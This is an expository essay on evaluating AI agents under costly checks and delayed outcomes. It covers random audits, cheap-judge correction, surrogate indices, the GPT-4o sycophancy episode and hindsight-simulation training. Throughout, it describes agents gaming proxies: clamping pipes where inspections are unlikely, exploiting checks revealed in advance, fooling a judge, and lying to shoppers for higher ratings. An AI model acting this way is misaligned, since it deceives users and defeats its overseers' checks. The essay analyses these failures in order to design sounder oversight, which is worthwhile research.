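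Better targeting also means that a reasonable penalty is enough. A clamp saves the agent €2,000, so the penalty has to exceed €2,000 divided by the chance of discovery. With digs spread over all the pipes, a clamp from the first year has a 1.5% chance of discovery before the contract ends, and the penalty must be more than €130,000. If the inspectors dig up 50 of the 500 repairs each year, the chance over three years is 27%, and about €7,400 is enough. A clamp fitted in the last year faces only one round of digs, so the penalty must be more than €20,000. If the penalty is very large but the chance of discovery is tiny, an agent that learns by trial and error would fit dozens of clamps before it was first penalised, even though the average effect is the same in theory.

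### Why the agent must not see the checks coming

These figures hold only if each repair has the stated chance of being checked. Suppose the inspectors never dig under roads because closing a road is expensive. Forty per cent of repairs are under roads, and the agent fits clamps at 5% of those and nowhere else. Then 2% of all repairs are bad, but the inspectors will find no clamps however many pavements they dig up.

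Expensive sites can have a lower chance of being checked. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) divides each costly finding by the probability the evaluator set for that check, so the probability can't be zero. The town could dig under roads at a quarter of the usual rate and count every clamp found there four times. The estimate would be right on average, though noisier.

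Random selection isn't enough if the agent learns the result too early. If the town draws its list by lottery in January and sends it to the contractor, the agent can do the listed repairs soundly and clamp everything else. The town should draw the list after the agent has finished the repairs and filled in the trenches. A policy can respond to anything the agent observes, so if some feature of a situation reveals that no check will follow, training on the town's score favors the clamp by €2,000 whenever that feature appears. The plant-watering robot could see whether it was in the monitored half of the room, but it watered the other half too because its reward model supplied the missing rewards. An agent that learns only from the penalties it receives has no substitute for missing feedback. Random and late checks also can't help if the agent can tamper with what the inspectors measure.

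### Training on cheap and costly labels together

Evaluators can often choose between a cheap check on everything and a costly check on a few cases. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, asked how to divide a fixed budget between the two. They trained a language model, Llama-3 8B, on yes-or-no questions, first with labels from a much smaller model and then with correct labels. They priced each correct label at $1 and each of the smaller model's labels at $0.10. The table gives the best accuracy they reached with this basic method, averaged over three sets of questions.

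| Budget | Accuracy | Share of weak labels in the best mix |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a very small budget, many weak labels work better than a few correct ones, because a handful of correct labels can't teach the model much. With a large budget, there is no reason to buy weak labels. With a budget in between, weak labels cheaply provide most of the improvement, and correct labels then improve the model more per dollar. Putting two example questions in the prompt raised accuracy by up to five percentage points at the same cost.

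These are small models from 2024. Even then, larger models needed fewer labels. Ten correct examples were enough for GPT-4o-mini to reach 92% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. In such cases, the labels mostly show the model which part of its existing knowledge people are asking for. That is encouraging for capable agents whose work is expensive to check, but all of these tasks had known answers, so the $1 label was guaranteed to be correct.

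### Correcting a cheap judge

Sometimes the aim is to measure how well an agent is doing rather than to train it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine cheap predictions $f$ for $N$ cases with true values $Y$ for a random sample of $n$ others:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(X_i) - Y_i\bigr).$$

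The first term is the average of the easily obtained values. The second is their average error, estimated from the cases where the true value is available.

In an invented example, an agent has written thousands of software patches. A cheap AI judge passes 80% of 10,000 of them. Engineers study another 200 random patches closely and find that the judge passed 24 bad ones and failed 4 good ones. Its average error is (24 − 4)/200, or 10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is that 70% of patches are good. The 95% margin is

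$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.13}{200} + \frac{0.16}{10{,}000}} \approx 5.1 \text{ points}.$$

The engineers' verdicts alone would give 70% with a margin of 6.4 points, and matching the combined estimate's precision would take about 315 verdicts. The judge alone would give a very precise but quite wrong estimate of 80%, with a margin of 0.8 points.

The engineers can use the same arithmetic to plan how many patches to study. To reduce the margin to 3 points, they would need about 600 with the judge's help, or about 900 without it. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives formulas for this kind of calculation and warns that people who count predictions as true labels will plan to collect too few real ones.

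The gain depends on how often the judge is wrong. If the judge's errors vary more than the true values do, the combined estimate is worse than the engineers' verdicts alone. A later version of the method, *PPI++* (2023), avoids this by adapting to the quality of the predictions. In their 2025 work on costs, Angelopoulos and colleagues calculate how often to buy the costly check when it costs $c_h$ and the cheap one costs $c_g$. If $V$ is the variance of the costly rating and $M$ the cheap rater's mean squared error, the best fixed rate is

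$$p = \sqrt{\frac{c_g}{c_h}\cdot\frac{M}{V - M}},$$

as long as $M$ is below $V \cdot c_h/(c_h + c_g)$. Otherwise the evaluator should pay for the costly check every time. For the patches, $V$ is 0.21 and $M$ is 0.14. If an engineer costs 100 times as much as the judge, engineers should study about 14% of the patches, and the same precision then costs 24% less than relying on engineers alone. With a judge that is wrong on only 2% of patches, the rate falls to about 3% and the saving rises to 84%.

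The condition is strict when faults are rare. If 2% of repairs are clamps, $V$ is 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.0196. A cheap inspection that gives the right yes-or-no verdict on 97% of repairs has an $M$ of 0.03, which is larger than $V$, so under this rule it doesn't help estimate the share of clamps. It might still help the town decide where to dig. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the best policy checks each case with a probability proportional to the cheap rater's typical error on similar cases, and always checks the most doubtful ones. To use this policy, an evaluator needs to know where the cheap rater tends to go wrong, and learning that also takes expensive labels.

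Correcting a model's bias has been cost-effective for ranking as well as for averages. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested ways to find the best few items by pairwise comparison. At most levels of accuracy, correcting a cheap model's bias was more cost-effective than paying for a frontier model. Only the frontier model found all of the best items, at a cost of about $0.42, so the last few points of accuracy were worth paying for.

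### What the costly check leaves out

The correction adjusts the judge's average pass rate, but not the individual scores an agent trains on. Subtracting 10 points from the pass rate doesn't change which of two patches the judge scores higher, so an agent trained on those scores still gains by fooling the judge. As the agent gets better at this, the judge passes more bad patches, and the correction from the first 200 goes out of date. The method requires the closely studied cases and the rest to come from the same population, so engineers would have to draw a new sample whenever the agent changes, or supply some of the training labels themselves.

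A more basic limit is that the formulas estimate the average of the engineers' ratings, so they don't correct for flaws the engineers miss. Suppose engineers would approve 70% of patches, but 5% of those contain a security hole that none of them would notice. Only 66.5% of patches are then good, but the estimate converges on 70% as the engineers study more patches.

The town's digs work so well because everyone already knows that clamps corrode. If the agent started lining cracked pipes with a new resin that costs €1,500, inspectors could dig up every lined pipe, see the whole repair and agree that it is watertight, and still not know whether it will last five years or fifty.

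## Outcomes that arrive late and the early measures that stand in for them

The town can't learn how long its resin linings will last from more inspections, because the outcome hasn't happened yet. A designer usually looks for a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts the late outcome. Whether an agent can safely pursue the surrogate depends on why the two are correlated.

### What delay adds to noise

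The town can change course after a noisy result if it arrives quickly, but by the time a late result arrives, many more decisions have been made. Suppose the town keeps renewing the agent's contract and the agent clamps 170 pipes a year. When the first clamps give way after fifteen years, the agent will have fitted about 2,550, which have saved €5.1 million in repair bills but will cost €51 million in bursts. If clamps gave way after a month, the town would have noticed after about 14. The number of decisions at risk is the rate of decisions multiplied by the delay, and software agents can make decisions very fast.

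Delay also leaves few independent outcomes to learn from. In thirty years the town can observe only two fifteen-year periods that don't overlap. Fitting more clamps in each period adds little, because they all share the same weather, water chemistry and batch of steel. Suppose half of all clamps give way within fifteen years on average, but shared conditions typically move that share by 10 percentage points from one period to the next. With $n$ clamps in each of $k$ periods, the standard error of the observed share, in percentage points, is

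$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\left(10^2 + \frac{50^2}{n}\right)}.$$

For one period, this is 10.2 points with 500 clamps and 10.0 points with 5,000. Four periods would halve it but take sixty years.

Conditions also change in the meantime. By the time the pipes burst, the town may have a different agent, supplier and water pressure. The data then describe a policy the town no longer uses, and collecting more of the same data doesn't make them current.

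Finally, a late result is hard to trace to the decision that caused it, which is the problem of *credit assignment*. In a simple model, $T$ independent decisions each raise or lower the final result by 1. To learn the effect of one decision, the designer compares runs in which it went one way with runs in which it went the other. The remaining $T-1$ decisions act as noise, so the number of runs needed grows in proportion to $T-1$. A result that depends on 100 decisions takes eleven times as many runs as one that depends on 10. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that training then drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful, such as a user's approval of the latest reply.

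Delay affects which projects people take on. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) cites evidence from cancer research that scientists favour treatments they can evaluate on short-run outcomes. Companies that train agents have a similar reason to favour tasks they can score quickly.

### A long task is not the same as a late outcome

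The length of an agent's task is the amount of work in it, while the delay of an outcome is the time between a decision and its result. An agent may spend a week on a mathematical proof that a program then checks in a minute, or it may take seconds to order a clamp for a pipe that bursts fifteen years later.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports rapid progress by public models on skills that matter for AI research and development. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time on METR's original plot of time horizons as four months. At that rate, a time horizon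 of 16 hours would grow to about 30,000 hours, or fifteen years of full-time work, in less than four years, but a clamp that takes fifteen years to give way would still take that long.

Kinniment and colleagues also remark that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. One reason is that too few tests are long enough. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with an earlier set of tasks, which had clear criteria for success. Performance is also hard to measure on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful.

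The same article, which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, connects this to training. Reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Rapid growth in time horizons is therefore poor evidence that agents are getting equally good at achieving outcomes that arrive late, but it does mean they will make more decisions before anyone sees those outcomes.

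### The surrogate index

The standard way to predict a late outcome from early measurements is the *surrogate index*, which the economist Susan Athey and colleagues developed. Suppose the town wants to know whether a primer makes resin linings last longer. It lines 400 pipes, using the primer on 200 of them chosen at random. After a year, inspectors test whether each lining's bond with the pipe is firm or loose. The town also has another city's records, in which 10% of linings with a firm bond and 60% of those with a loose bond failed within fifteen years.

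| | Firm after a year | Loose after a year | Predicted to fail within fifteen years |
|---|---|---|---|
| With primer | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15% |
| Without primer | 70% | 30% | 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60% = 25% |

The town now has an estimate after one year instead of fifteen: the primer prevents failure in 10 linings out of 100.

Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, set out the general method. Let $A$ be the treatment, here primer or no primer, $M$ the early measurements, $X$ what the experimenter knew about each case beforehand, and $Y$ the late outcome. The index is the average late outcome in the historical data $H$ among cases with the same early measurements and background:

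$$\tilde{Y} = \mathbb{E}_H[\,Y \mid M, X\,].$$

The experimenter calculates $\tilde{Y}$ for every case in the new experiment and compares its average across the treatment groups. The difference equals the true average effect on $Y$ if three assumptions hold.

1. *Unconfounded treatment.* Among cases with the same background, the treatment is unrelated to how each case would turn out under either option, and each option has some chance of being used. In symbols, $A \perp (Y(a), M(a)) \mid X$ and $0 < P(A = a \mid X) < 1$, where $\perp$ means "is independent of" and $Y(a)$ is the outcome that would follow treatment $a$. A lottery guarantees this. Letting crews save the primer for the best pipes would violate it.
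2. *Surrogacy.* Once the early measurements and background are known, the treatment carries no further information about the late outcome: $A \perp Y \mid M, X$ in the experiment. This fails if the primer slowly corrodes the iron under a firm bond.
3. *Comparability.* The late outcome has the same distribution, given the early measurements and background, in the experiment as in the historical data: $Y \mid M, X, E \sim Y \mid M, X, H$, where $E$ marks the experiment. This fails if the other city has softer water, or if its inspectors called more bonds "firm".

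An experimenter can ensure only the first assumption by design. If the treatment also affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the early measurements, the experimenter can't detect this from the data, because the treatment and the late outcome never appear in the same dataset (Hung and Chen, 2026, *The Proximal Surrogate Index*).

Surrogacy can fail even if primer affects the lining only through the bond. Suppose sound iron bonds better and lasts longer, and nobody recorded the state of the iron. In the old records, a firm bond is partly a sign of sound iron. Primer makes the resin stick to poor iron as well, so more than 10% of the firmly bonded, primed linings will fail. Bibaut and colleagues describe the same problem on streaming services. People with more free time watch more and are more likely to keep their subscriptions, so an index built from viewing records overstates how much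 extra viewing improves retention.

A designer who only has to choose between options can accept some error. Yang and colleagues show that a biased index still picks the right option for each case as long as it gets the sign of the difference between the options right. If the primer prevents 3 failures in 100 rather than the estimated 10, the town should still buy it, provided that preventing 3 is worth the price.

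They tested this at *The Boston Globe*, which wanted to decide which digital subscribers should get a discount. In the first experiment, with about 45,000 subscribers, the discount cut the price from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. They used six months of payments and reading to predict long-term revenue, then used the predictions to choose who should get the offer. The resulting policy did better than one based on a simple short-term proxy. Its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of a policy learned from the actual long-term outcomes, and the data ruled out a large loss from using the surrogates, though not a small one. They estimated that two such experiments gained $4–5 million over three years.

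### When the surrogate improves and the outcome gets worse

The *surrogate paradox* occurs when a treatment improves an early measurement that normally goes with a better outcome, and yet makes the outcome worse. Suppose the town lowers the water pressure at night and the number of leaking pipes falls from 500 to 300. In the town's records, every ten fewer leaks have gone with one fewer burst, so the index predicts 20 fewer bursts, a saving of €400,000. But the pressure now falls every evening and rises every morning. The swings fatigue old joints and cause 30 additional bursts. The total effect is

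$$-20 + 30 = +10 \text{ bursts},$$

which costs the town €200,000.

A perfect leak detector would give the same wrong prediction, because the pressure swings cause bursts without first causing leaks. The town could include pressure swings among its early measurements, but this would help only if its records included pipes that had been through them. If the pressure used to be constant, the old data contain no information about how swings affect pipes.

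The standard real case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) of the late 1980s. Among people who have had a heart attack, irregular heartbeats predict sudden death. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress irregular beats, and doctors prescribed them in the hope of preventing deaths. CAST compared them with a placebo in 1,498 patients who had already improved on the early measure, because the drugs had suppressed their irregular beats. Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported in 1991 that after ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. The usual explanation is that the drugs can themselves trigger fatal heart rhythms, an effect that, like the pressure swings, bypasses the surrogate.

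The paradox can also occur without such a route. Bibaut and colleagues describe a streaming service that changes its product so that loyal subscribers watch much more and wavering ones slightly less. If 900 loyal subscribers each watch two more hours a week and 100 wavering ones each watch half an hour less (the numbers are made up), average viewing rises by 1.75 hours, but the average doesn't show whose viewing changed. The loyal subscribers would have stayed anyway, while some of the wavering ones now cancel, so retention falls.

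### What online platforms have found

The best evidence on how common these paradoxes are comes from online platforms. The large ones run more than 10,000 randomised experiments a year, most lasting between three days and three months, although the companies care about results over quarters or years. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report on a one-day workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities discussed how well short experiments predict long-run effects. Their standard problem was to predict from seven days of clicks, likes and return visits how a change to a ranking algorithm would affect the number of daily users over six months.

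Most participants thought that effects seldom change sign between the short run and the long run, and that published work exaggerates how often this happens because reversals are more interesting to publish. Microsoft looked for an experiment with a significant effect in one direction that later became significant in the other, and could not find one. Changes in size are more common. When Pinterest began to show notification badges, daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%.

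Participants also agreed that an *autosurrogate*, the short-run version of the metric the company cares about, is often hard to beat. For example, a company would use viewing over two weeks to predict viewing over two months. Managers tend to distrust a complicated index built from many measurements when nobody can explain why it moved.

The most detailed figures come from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared predictions from 14 days of data with direct measurements over 63 days, for 1,098 treatment groups in 200 tests. The predictions and the measurements led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

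That figure should be compared with a baseline of about 79%, because that share of the two-month measurements showed no significant effect and a rule that always concluded this would have agreed with them. The 63-day average also includes the first 14 days, so the early data make up 22% of the late outcome. The two-week index agreed less often with the two-month results on which changes to launch. Of the changes that a team would have launched based on the index, 79% also had a significant positive effect at two months, and these were 65% of all the changes that had one.

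Zhang and colleagues still conclude that short tests are probably better for Netflix. Two-week tests find 65% of the successes, so Netflix would need about 53% more of them to make the same gains, and switching from two-month tests makes room for up to 300% more. This assumes that additional tests cost little and that the benefits of successful changes add up. None of the changes with a significantly positive index reading turned out to be significantly harmful at two months. However, only about 150 of the treatment groups had a significant reading, positive or negative. Even if all 150 had been positive and independent, finding no harmful changes among them would be compatible with a true rate of up to 2%.

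### Reversals, and effects that keep growing

The workshop participants said reversals are more likely with changes to signals of content quality, games that push players hard to spend money, and some pricing experiments. The content-quality examples that Sigerson and colleagues collected share a pattern.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed several quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users | After one month, more activity by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions | After two years, less activity overall |
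| YouTube gave "trashy" or tabloid-style videos a lower ranking score | After three weeks, watch time down 0.5% | After three months, watch time higher than in the comparison group |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | After a year, more time spent than in the comparison group |

In the Facebook ranking experiment, most of the effect came from switching off the terms that counted against clickbait and pages that exist mainly to show ads. An agent told to increase activity over three weeks would therefore have learned to promote clickbait. An experiment at Microsoft's Bing search engine suggests how such early gains can reverse. When Bing deliberately made its results less relevant, people refined their searches more to complete the same task, but they gradually lost confidence in Bing and came back less often.

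An effect can also keep its sign but grow larger than an early measurement suggests. In a 21-month experiment, the music service Pandora varied the number of advertisements that listeners heard. Effects after a year could be more than twice as large as after two months. Analysts also estimated the long-term effects from ordinary usage data, using many control variables and several standard statistical methods, but their estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. Sigerson and colleagues therefore prefer surrogates learned from past experiments to those learned from observing users.

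Even experiments can make an early effect look like a better predictor of the late effect than it is. Suppose a company randomly splits its users into two groups, treats both the same, and repeats this many times. By chance, one group will sometimes contain more heavy users, and that group will be more active both early and late. A plot of late differences against early differences will then show a strong relationship, even though no treatment caused it. Analysts can avoid this by splitting each experiment's users into halves and measuring the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other.

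All this makes the workshop's reassuring conclusion plausible for typical product changes, but it rests partly on the participants' judgement. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies usually stop a test early if the results are clearly bad, so few long experiments show what happens after a bad start. The late outcome in these studies is the company's long-term metric, such as daily users, which is itself only a proxy for whether the product benefits people.

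### When an agent optimises the surrogate

The platforms' evidence is mostly about small changes that people designed and tested one at a time, whereas an agent that pursues a surrogate searches for whatever raises it most. Yang and colleagues prove that, under the three assumptions, the policy with the highest average index is also the best policy for the late outcome. But the assumptions must hold for every action a policy might choose, and an agent may have far more actions available than any experimenter has tested.

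Suppose the town rewards the agent according to the predicted life of each lining. The agent tries a fast-setting resin whose bond is always firm after a year. The index predicts that 10% of these linings will fail, which is better than the 15% for ordinary resin with primer. But the new resin is brittle, and half of the linings crack within fifteen years. The old records contain no brittle resin, so a firm bond was a good sign in those records. Even a perfectly randomised trial of the new resin would produce the same wrong prediction, because random assignment guarantees only the first assumption. The agent could settle on this resin through trial and error against the index, without intending to exploit the bond test.

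The town's index applies the failure rates of earlier linings to new ones, so training favours whatever those rates overvalue. The same problem arose with the cleaning robot, when the reward model kept applying the owner's old beliefs after the robot had changed.

People can also make a surrogate like this unreliable. One workshop participant described a company that finds a correlation between activity after 7 days and activity after 60 days. If the company then sends every user a notification on day 7, activity rises that day, but the reason for the earlier correlation is gone. Participants generally agreed that a surrogate works well only for the class of changes tested in the experiments it was based on.

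Testing a surrogate on a sample of ordinary changes gives limited protection when an agent searches for actions that score highly on it. Suppose one in 1,000 of the available actions raises the surrogate sharply while harming the outcome. A validation study of 1,098 randomly chosen actions, the number of treatment groups Netflix had, would have a 33% chance ($0.999^{1098}$) of including none of these harmful actions. An agent that searched 100,000 actions for the highest score would find about 100 of them, and would pick one if it scored best. Theorems on over-optimised proxies concern how much damage such a search can do.

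An agent also keeps acting after the early measurement. A surrogate measured after a year can't reflect what the agent will do in the second year, and an objective that stops at the bond test gives the agent no reason to look after the lining afterwards. Permanent changes cause a similar problem for online platforms. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) found violations of both surrogacy and comparability in data from 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. They suggest predicting a new experiment's late effect from the past experiments with the most similar early effects. This approach drops the surrogacy assumption and relaxes comparability, but it still needs relevant past experiments. There are none for the brittle resin, whose early results would match those of good linings.

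Surrogates can still be useful for agents. If an agent only chooses among familiar options, as when it decides which subscribers get one of a few discounts, its situation is close to the one the platforms have studied. The designer can also keep collecting late outcomes. In their second experiment, with about 95,000 subscribers and six possible offers, Yang and colleagues kept some randomness in the policy. They recalculated the best offer for each subscriber on many resampled versions of the data, and gave each offer a probability equal to the share of versions in which it was best. Offers that looked slightly worse still went to some people, so later results could correct the policy.

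The town could likewise restrict the agent to materials with a known history and allow new resins only in a small random trial. That would limit the number of brittle linings, but the trial's final result would still take fifteen years. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment. Even a few such experiments can show whether a surrogate works, though learning a surrogate from experiments alone takes at least as many experiments as it has components.

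### Advice whose results almost nobody measures

The platforms record their late outcomes, but the companies behind language models rarely find out what happened after people asked for advice about their relationships, habits or hard decisions. Anderson and colleagues argue that training therefore relies on whether users like a reply, which rewards agreement and reassurance. In their example, someone asks repeatedly about a romantic interest's ambiguous behaviour, and the model answers each time that the other person is probably just busy. Each answer may be reasonable by itself, but over several weeks the answers can keep the person from looking honestly at the situation, and no rating of a single reply would penalise that.

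They propose that companies offer an optional mode that they train and evaluate for users' long-term well-being. Users who agreed to it would answer questions days or weeks later, for instance about regret or progress towards their goals. Established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale could help to evaluate the mode. For training, Anderson and colleagues describe three signals of increasing cost:

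- features of single replies that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping a person to tolerate uncertainty;
- a model that predicts how a conversation will eventually turn out from its first part;
- direct comparisons between whole conversations, according to how things turned out for the user.

The predictive model would amount to a surrogate index, with the first part of the conversation as the early measurement. It would therefore need historical records that include the late outcome, which the companies lack. The link between conversation and outcome would also have to hold after a model is trained on the prediction. If users who say "that's a hard thing to hear, but thank you" tend to do better later, the trained model could learn to get users to say this without giving them the useful advice.

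Critics may object that follow-up is too noisy, sparse and intrusive to train on. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is difficult and must protect privacy, but reply that the present alternative is to optimise engagement, which also shapes people's lives and which nobody audits for long-run effects. That is a good argument for starting to measure, but it doesn't show that the answers would be accurate enough to train on. Missing answers could mislead badly. Suppose an assistant's advice helps 500 users and harms 500, and the follow-up is answered by 20% of those it helped but only 5% of those it harmed. The company would receive 100 good reports and 25 bad ones, and conclude that the advice helped 80% of users. If the company trained the assistant on the average report, the assistant would score higher whenever fewer of the people it harmed answered.

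## Judging after simulated consequences, or step by step in advance

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

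Before release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

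OpenAI's early assessment covered several changes made at once, so it doesn't show how much the thumbs-up feedback contributed. But a thumbs-up can only record what someone thinks of a reply before finding out how the advice turns out. Researchers have proposed two ways to give feedback that takes later results into account. One is to show evaluators simulated consequences before they judge. The other is to have an overseer judge each step in advance by how much it seems likely to help.

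### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, developed the first approach, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They consider an assistant that gives advice to a user, who then acts on it. After the conversation the user is in some internal state $z$, which includes whatever the assistant has led them to believe. Let $EU(s, z)$ be the user's expected utility if the world is really in state $s$ and they act as a person in internal state $z$ would. A user who rates the conversation straight away reports its *foresight value*,

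$$V_{\text{foresight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[EU(s, z)\right],$$

where $b$ is the user's own belief about the state. The *hindsight value* replaces this belief with the probabilities $P^W$ of a world model, a program that predicts consequences:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\left[EU(s, z)\right].$$

Both values depend on $z$ because the assistant's advice affects what the user does. But the assistant can also raise the foresight value by making the user more optimistic. To keep that optimism from affecting the hindsight value, Liang and colleagues propose leaving the conversation out of the world model's input. The assistant can then influence which product someone buys, but not how well the simulated product works.

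Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three in the shop has it. Buying a suitable television is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the assistant tells the truth, the shopper leaves, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If it falsely claims that one of the televisions has 8K, and the shopper becomes 95% sure of this, the foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. With an accurate world model, the hindsight value is −1.

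The world model doesn't have to be perfect. If it gave the television a 30% chance of having 8K, the lie would have a hindsight value of −0.4, still worse than telling the truth. Liang and colleagues emphasise that such errors don't depend on what the assistant says, so it has no incentive to distort them. But if the world model put the chance at 60%, the lie's value would be 0.2 and training would favour it. Hindsight simulation removes the reward for raising false hopes, but training can still favour a product that the simulator overrates.

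The training has five steps:

1. The assistant answers a user's questions.
2. The user, who may be real or simulated, makes a decision.
3. The world model simulates what happens next.
4. An evaluator who has seen both the conversation and the simulated outcome gives feedback.
5. Standard preference training adjusts the assistant to fit the feedback.

The evaluator still sees the conversation in step 4, so a charming assistant might get better ratings than a blunt one whose advice led to the same outcome.

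### Shopping, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each test, the assistant received a table with the prices and eight features of three options, some marked as unspecified. The user had one firm requirement and had to ask the assistant about it. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the users and the outcomes and chose the better of two conversations, producing 11,000 comparisons for each kind of advice.

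They scored each decision by its *true utility*. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that fails the requirement scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, if the user requires 8K and two televisions have it, at $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77. Satisfaction is the user's rating, rescaled from −1 to 1. The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B.

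| Training method and feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation, immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct preference optimisation, after simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning, immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning, after simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback and a reward model, users were almost perfectly satisfied, but on average they would have done better to buy nothing. Their average true utility was −0.71, so at least 71% of them bought something that failed their requirement, since no other result scores below zero. Feedback given after simulated outcomes raised the average above zero, though it remained far below the maximum of 1. When the small assistant's own model simulated the outcomes instead of the 70B model, true utility was 0.12, so a weaker simulator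 kept most of the benefit. In restaurant and course advice from Llama-3-8B, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered true utility, while hindsight feedback improved true utility.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with a Llama-3-8B assistant. Half used one trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained on hindsight feedback. Participants rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, then decided whether to return the item.

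| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The assistants' first ratings were almost the same, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can mislead, at least about a hidden fact that a buyer soon discovers. The study covered only ten shopping scenarios. In a separate check, the simulated evaluator agreed with the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios tested, but that result is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 74%.

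People who judge an assistant in hindsight can still miss what it left out. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the assistant mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it and it met the requirement, so the outcome didn't reveal that they could have saved $180. Liang and colleagues had trained this assistant with *partial hindsight*, in which users learn only about the option they chose. *Oracle hindsight*, in which users see the facts about every option, would expose the omission, but outside a simulation people seldom find out how the other choice would have gone.

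### Newer work on simulated and replayed outcomes

Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B date from 2023 and 2024, and current models may respond differently to the same training. Later work uses hindsight in other ways. In *ReLiveGym* (2026), agents act through weeks of replayed real events. After each simulated day, a program adds a note to the agent's memory with its past commitments, what happened and figures such as its number of false alarms. Another method runs three agents at once and accepts each day's commitments only from the one that has done best so far. Replaying real events avoids a simulator's mistakes, but it works only for events that have already happened.

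*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) tries to make simulated users more realistic. Several language models each simulate a user from the same written description, and a judge compares the results with the user's real conversation. A model then rewrites the description to correct the differences, and the process repeats. This could make step 2 of hindsight simulation more accurate, but not for a consequence that takes fifteen years to appear, because there is no record of it yet to compare with the simulation.

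### Rare and distant consequences

Even an accurate simulator can lead to bad advice about rare events if evaluators judge one simulated outcome at a time. Suppose an assistant can recommend a heater that is €20 cheaper than a safe one but burns down one house in 5,000, at a cost of €300,000. On average, the fires cost €60 per heater, so the recommendation leaves customers €40 worse off. But an evaluator who compares single outcomes will prefer the cheap heater 4,999 times out of 5,000, because a fire counts as only one lost comparison, however much it costs. Evaluators would need to see an average over many simulated outcomes, or put a price on each outcome.

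The simulation also has to run long enough to reach distant events. Liang and colleagues prove that the more steps $N$ an evaluator sees, the closer their choices get to those of someone who sees all the consequences. The largest difference in return that can remain unseen is proportional to $\gamma^{N+1}$. If the town discounts at 3% a year, fifteen simulated years still leave up to $0.97^{16}$, or 61%, of the largest possible difference unseen. That is a worst case, and fifteen years would be enough to show most of the bursting clamps. But the theorem assumes that evaluators see real consequences, so it doesn't bound the damage from a simulator that gets those years wrong.

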